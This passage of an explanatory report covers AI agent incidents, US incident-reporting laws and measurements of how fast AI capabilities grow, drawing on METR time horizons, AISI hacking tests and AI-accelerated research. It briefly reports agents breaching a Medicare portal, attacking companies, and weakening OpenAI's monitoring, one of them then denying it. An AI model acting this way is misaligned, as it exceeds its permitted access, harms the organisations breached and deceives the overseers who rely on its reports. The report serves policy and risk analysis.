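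Anthropic has agreed to another METR investigation, this one covering its four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. OpenAI's outside investigators had six days on its premises and could not examine how the first message board developed. Both companies chose to invite METR and negotiated what it could see.

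### When a developer has to tell anyone

Developers have so far disclosed most incidents voluntarily, and often late. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by October 16, most of them from May or June. The collection is valuable because few companies publish such cases, but it can't show how often the agents misbehave, since it contains only what OpenAI noticed and decided to release.

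The clearest example of a harmful delay comes from Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the government didn't learn of the breach until September. Until then, the people responsible for the portal had no reason to check what the agent had reached or to close the gap it had used. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

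Two American states have passed laws that require some incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the law gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

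SB 53, as enacted in 2025, covers models that a company has never released, because it defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used in training. It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower. It covers three kinds of actual harm: death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Nothing published about the break-ins at Hugging Face, Medicare or the companies that Anthropic's agents attacked suggests harm of this kind, so this rule probably wouldn't have required a developer to report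 any of them to the state.

The definition also includes cases without injuries in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. For these cases, the law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke such deception. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so the exception might not apply to it. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring come closer to fitting this category, particularly the one that denied doing so. But the behaviour must also demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

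New York modelled much of its Act on California's law, so similar limits probably apply there. Under both laws, the reports go to state authorities, so neither deadline would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government even if the Medicare breach had qualified.

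## How fast these capabilities grow

METR thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. How long that judgement holds depends on how fast capability grows. People often describe this growth as "compounding", but the word covers four different processes:

- *Better tools and harnesses* let a fixed model do more. A company can add a browser or a larger working budget in an afternoon.
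- *Better models* have more ability with the same tools.
- *AI that helps build AI* changes how quickly better models arrive.
- *Spread* brings an existing ability to more developers and users. The best model gets no better, but more people have something close to it.

All four could raise the risk from the office worker's email assistant within a year. Its supplier might connect it to more services, replace the model behind it, and release the next replacement sooner than expected. Strangers would also get better models for writing the instructions they plant for it to read. Of the four, only the use of AI to build AI could be self-reinforcing, because better AI could help build still better AI.

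### What true compounding would look like

AI capabilities could compound like savings at a fixed rate of interest, with each doubling taking as long as the one before. A stronger claim is that their growth speeds up, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Acceleration requires a feedback loop, which Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides into three links. A more capable model supplies more research labour, that labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. Davidson asks whether this loop is strong enough to accelerate growth even if computing power stays fixed.

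A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose each step of progress makes research faster by a share *s*, but the next step takes a share *d* more work because researchers make the easy discoveries first. If the last step took T months, the next one takes

T′ = T × (1 + d) / (1 + s)

Suppose the first step takes ten months and s is 20%. If d is 10%, the next three steps take about 9.2, 8.4 and 7.7 months, and progress accelerates. If d is also 20%, every step takes ten months, even though AI does more of the work each time. If d is 30%, progress slows. So evidence that AI speeds up research does not by itself show true compounding.

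Better evidence would be a doubling time that kept getting shorter over several doublings. One fast period is not enough, because a laboratory that hands its programming to agents may double its speed once and then stay at that speed. Researchers would also have to trace the shortening to work done by AI and rule out more computing power, more staff or a single new training method as the cause.

### The same model with better tools

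The idea that tools can substitute for training goes back at least to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), by Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and others. They compared the benefit of tools, prompting methods and harnesses with the benefit of more training compute. Most of the improvements they surveyed helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Those results come from models much weaker than today's, so they don't show how much tools add now.

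AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that varied only the token limit, using six hacking tasks that would each take an expert at least eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the model solved five on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. In larger simulated attacks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and expected results to keep improving beyond that. Recent models gained the most from a higher limit, so tests with a low limit increasingly understate what a well-funded user could do.

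A harness can also reduce what a model achieves, as CaMeL's policies did, or what it attempts, as OpenAI's Codex harness did. A useful comparison of harnesses therefore has to measure both.

Harnesses also affect how to interpret trends in capability. Before testing a model, METR tries it on a small set of tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes spurious failures. Its results therefore measure the model and harness together. AISI uses a simple harness and a fixed token limit so that it can compare models over time.

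AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks over a similar period. The tasks differ, but the similar rates suggest that most of the recent growth comes from better models rather than better harnesses.

### How METR measures time horizons

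A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because benchmark scores are weak evidence of what a model can do in practice.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and it averages the times of their successful attempts. It then gives each task to an agent, usually six times, and checks the runs for reward hacking. Finally, it fits a curve to the results:

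P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, P(t) is the agent's chance of completing it, H is the time horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is 50%.

The same curve gives the horizon at other levels of reliability. As an illustration, if β were 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 6.8 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. But for an agent that makes payments or deletes files, the 99% horizon would matter more than the 50% horizon.

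In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon means that an agent is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish much faster than people, so the horizon isn't how long an agent works by itself. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

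The people METR pays also know little about a project before they start. An employee who knows the code may do in 30 minutes what takes a new contractor two hours, so a two-hour horizon may represent much less than two hours of that employee's work.

### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about one hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

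The two endpoints give a slightly slower rate:

log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 doublings

20 months / 4.75 ≈ 4.2 months per doubling

If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have grown about 47-fold in 20 months instead of 27-fold. The two results are compatible because METR used different sets of tasks in 2025 and 2026, and a trend fitted to many models doesn't have to pass through the first and last. A doubling time of roughly four months fits both.

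The rate of growth is more certain than the horizon itself. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228. The larger set included 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. By May, it warned that horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The main untested problem is that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the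 doubling time as well.

Equal growth in the time horizon also doesn't always mean an equal gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult METR's tasks are for AI, and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. A model's horizon could therefore rise tenfold, from three minutes to 30, with only a small improvement, but another tenfold rise, to five hours, required a much larger one.

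Before 2024, time horizons grew about threefold a year, doubling every seven or eight months. Part of the later acceleration may have come from models passing through the easy range between two and 30 minutes. But the growth since March 2025 started from a time horizon of an hour, above that range, so Fithian's result gives no reason to discount it.

### Two versions of one model

AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show how much can change between versions of a model with the same name. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the version AISI tested in April 2026, and AISI reported on a newer version about a month later. Both versions attempted two cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

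| Version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| First | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Newer | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the rise from three to six. The result on "Cooling Tower" is more important, because no model had completed that range before and one success is enough to show a capability. The first version got stuck in the office part of the network, before it reached the industrial equipment. A company that approved the model by name, based on the April results, would have underestimated the newer version.

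Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found a large difference between an early version of Mythos Preview and the one Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. Epoch AI put the April version about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability since early 2025.

AISI has also shortened its estimate of the doubling time. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this faster trend.

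The apparent acceleration began when developers introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. A new method like this can produce a period of rapid progress without any feedback loop. AISI says it can't yet tell whether the latest two models mark a new trend or an isolated jump. Its tasks are also becoming too easy to settle the question, since Mythos Preview solved the six longest on every attempt.

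The cyber ranges are easier than most real targets because they have no defenders and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly protected networks once it has access to them, but doesn't claim that it could break into a well-defended company.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence about AI's contribution to AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have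 been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier pace.

The public part of the evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, which would make the later growth look faster than it was.

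METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if progress doubled from one unit a year to two, it would have reached about 1.2 units without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model.

Outsiders can't check the central estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying this protected information that could speed up other developers. METR said much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

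Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the estimate and sees no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. But Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The case for continuing acceleration depends largely on models that only Anthropic and its invited reviewers have seen.

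Anthropic's staff increasingly rely on AI, according to the company's own figures. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that daily code contributed per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). In a September post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models.

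Producing more code doesn't increase progress by the same factor. Anthropic had reported earlier in the year that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that under standard economic assumptions this meant coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, but others at METR disagreed.

The dispute is about how far code can replace other work. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code and half on other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if agents made coding instant, the researchers could complete only twice as many projects, so they would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase must therefore include code they would not have bothered to write before, such as quick tests of unlikely ideas. Some of that code is useful, but it is probably worth less per line.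 A reader who responded to Kwa described this effect at their workplace, where staff tested more ideas at a lower cost but found good ones about as often as before.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured skill at deciding which experiment to run next, which is closer to research judgement. Models and 24 experts designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the result carries over to real projects, it weakens the argument that a shortage of compute will soon slow AI research, because the same compute would produce more findings. But choosing experiments for a given task is easier than deciding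 which questions a laboratory should study.

Similarly, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It expects overall progress to grow more slowly than the amount of code and the number of experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

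These findings are good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, but much weaker evidence that the speedup compounds. METR compared two periods, so its result could reflect a one-time increase in speed. Training compute also kept growing, though no faster than before, so nobody has observed the loop with compute held fixed.

Davidson reaches a similar conclusion. Because of the report, Davidson expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but considers a self-sustaining acceleration afterwards only moderately more likely. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of compute makes extra research labour almost useless, but the shortage could still take effect later.

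### How abilities spread

Leading developers can limit access to a powerful model only temporarily. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. On June 9, it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). The restriction gave defenders about two months to prepare.

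Other developers catch up as well, partly through distillation. The best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are now Chinese and some months behind the best public models from American companies. The exact lag depends on the skill. If it were six months and time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, an open-weight model would have about a third of the leading model's horizon:

2^(−6/3.6) ≈ 0.31

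This is a large gap at any given moment, but a fixed lag means that open-weight models will have the abilities of today's best public models in six months. As with a distilled model, whoever runs an open-weight model chooses its tools and safeguards, and the original developer can't withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous.

The lag behind the best public model also understates how far most people are from the frontier. Laboratories have stronger models they haven't released, and Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that laboratories use their models with around 10,000 times as much compute as an ordinary user. The most capable agents therefore appear inside a few companies, as they did in the Hugging Face incident, before similar abilities reach everyone else.

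### Why effects may come more slowly

Success on checkable tasks doesn't always carry over to ordinary work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily apply reinforcement learning to code and mathematics, where software can check the answer, but less easily to tasks where success is ill-defined or takes months to become clear.

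Code that passes its tests may still not be good enough to use. A study in *Notes*, METR's collection of shorter research updates, examined changes that agents had made to existing software by early 2026. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

Epoch AI found a similar gap in November 2026 with more recent models, as it reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* It gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None met its standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level when analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on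 Epoch's benchmark index.

On OpenAI's internal tasks, agents also perform well below what the time horizons might suggest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A success rate near half suggests a time horizon of roughly two to four hours on OpenAI's real work, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. The agents did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model.

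In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes the same comparison at 80% reliability. Extrapolations from METR's data gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also argues that the gap is widening. If so, METR's time horizons overstate both how useful agents are at work and how fast that usefulness is growing. However, the comparison relies on converting benchmark scores into time horizons, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in subject, how much background knowledge they need and who judges the result.

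In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But companies still have to redesign jobs, check results and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and these changes take years. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence.

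This is a strong argument about productivity and employment. It is less reassuring about the risks from an agent with tools and network access, because those risks can arise without any organisation redesigning anything. Connecting an agent to a mailbox takes minutes. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, before any customers were using the internal model behind most of it.

Unreliable agents can also be dangerous. An employer may have little use for an agent that completes a task in three attempts out of ten, but an attacker may need only one success. OpenAI's agents did the most harm on tasks they couldn't solve. Poor results on real work are therefore more certain to delay the benefits of AI than to reduce its risks.

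### What a yearly review misses

Companies often review access rights once a year. This works reasonably well for employees, whose abilities change slowly. For an agent, the growth in its time horizon between two reviews is

G = 2^(m/d)

where m is the number of months between reviews and d the doubling time. The table compares METR's current estimate, the rate calculated from the endpoints, and the approximate rate before 2024.

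| Time between reviews | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 4.2 months | Doubling every 7.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 7 times | 3 times |

Suppose a company gives its email assistant a command line in January, when the model behind it can complete three-hour tasks half the time. If the supplier always uses the latest model and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the assistant will be able to complete 30-hour tasks half the time by the following January, even though its permissions haven't changed. AISI, which specialises in testing such models, reassessed internet access too late as capabilities advanced.

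A tenfold longer time horizon doesn't mean ten times the risk. The newer model may be more cautious, harder to redirect or better at noticing its own mistakes. It may also have improved little at the kind of work the company gives it. But people tend to assign longer tasks to more capable agents. If the assistant's tasks involve ten times as many steps, the chance of a harmful error at each step has to fall to about a tenth of what it was to keep the risk per task the same.

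A company can record which exact model version, harness and token budget it approved, and repeat the review when any of them changes. Reviewing every permission every few months would take a lot of work and could still miss a large change, such as the one between the two versions of Mythos Preview. The company can also set different review intervals for different tools. An assistant's access to a weather service can probably go a year without review, but approval to use a command line or a payment system should apply only to the model version the company tested.
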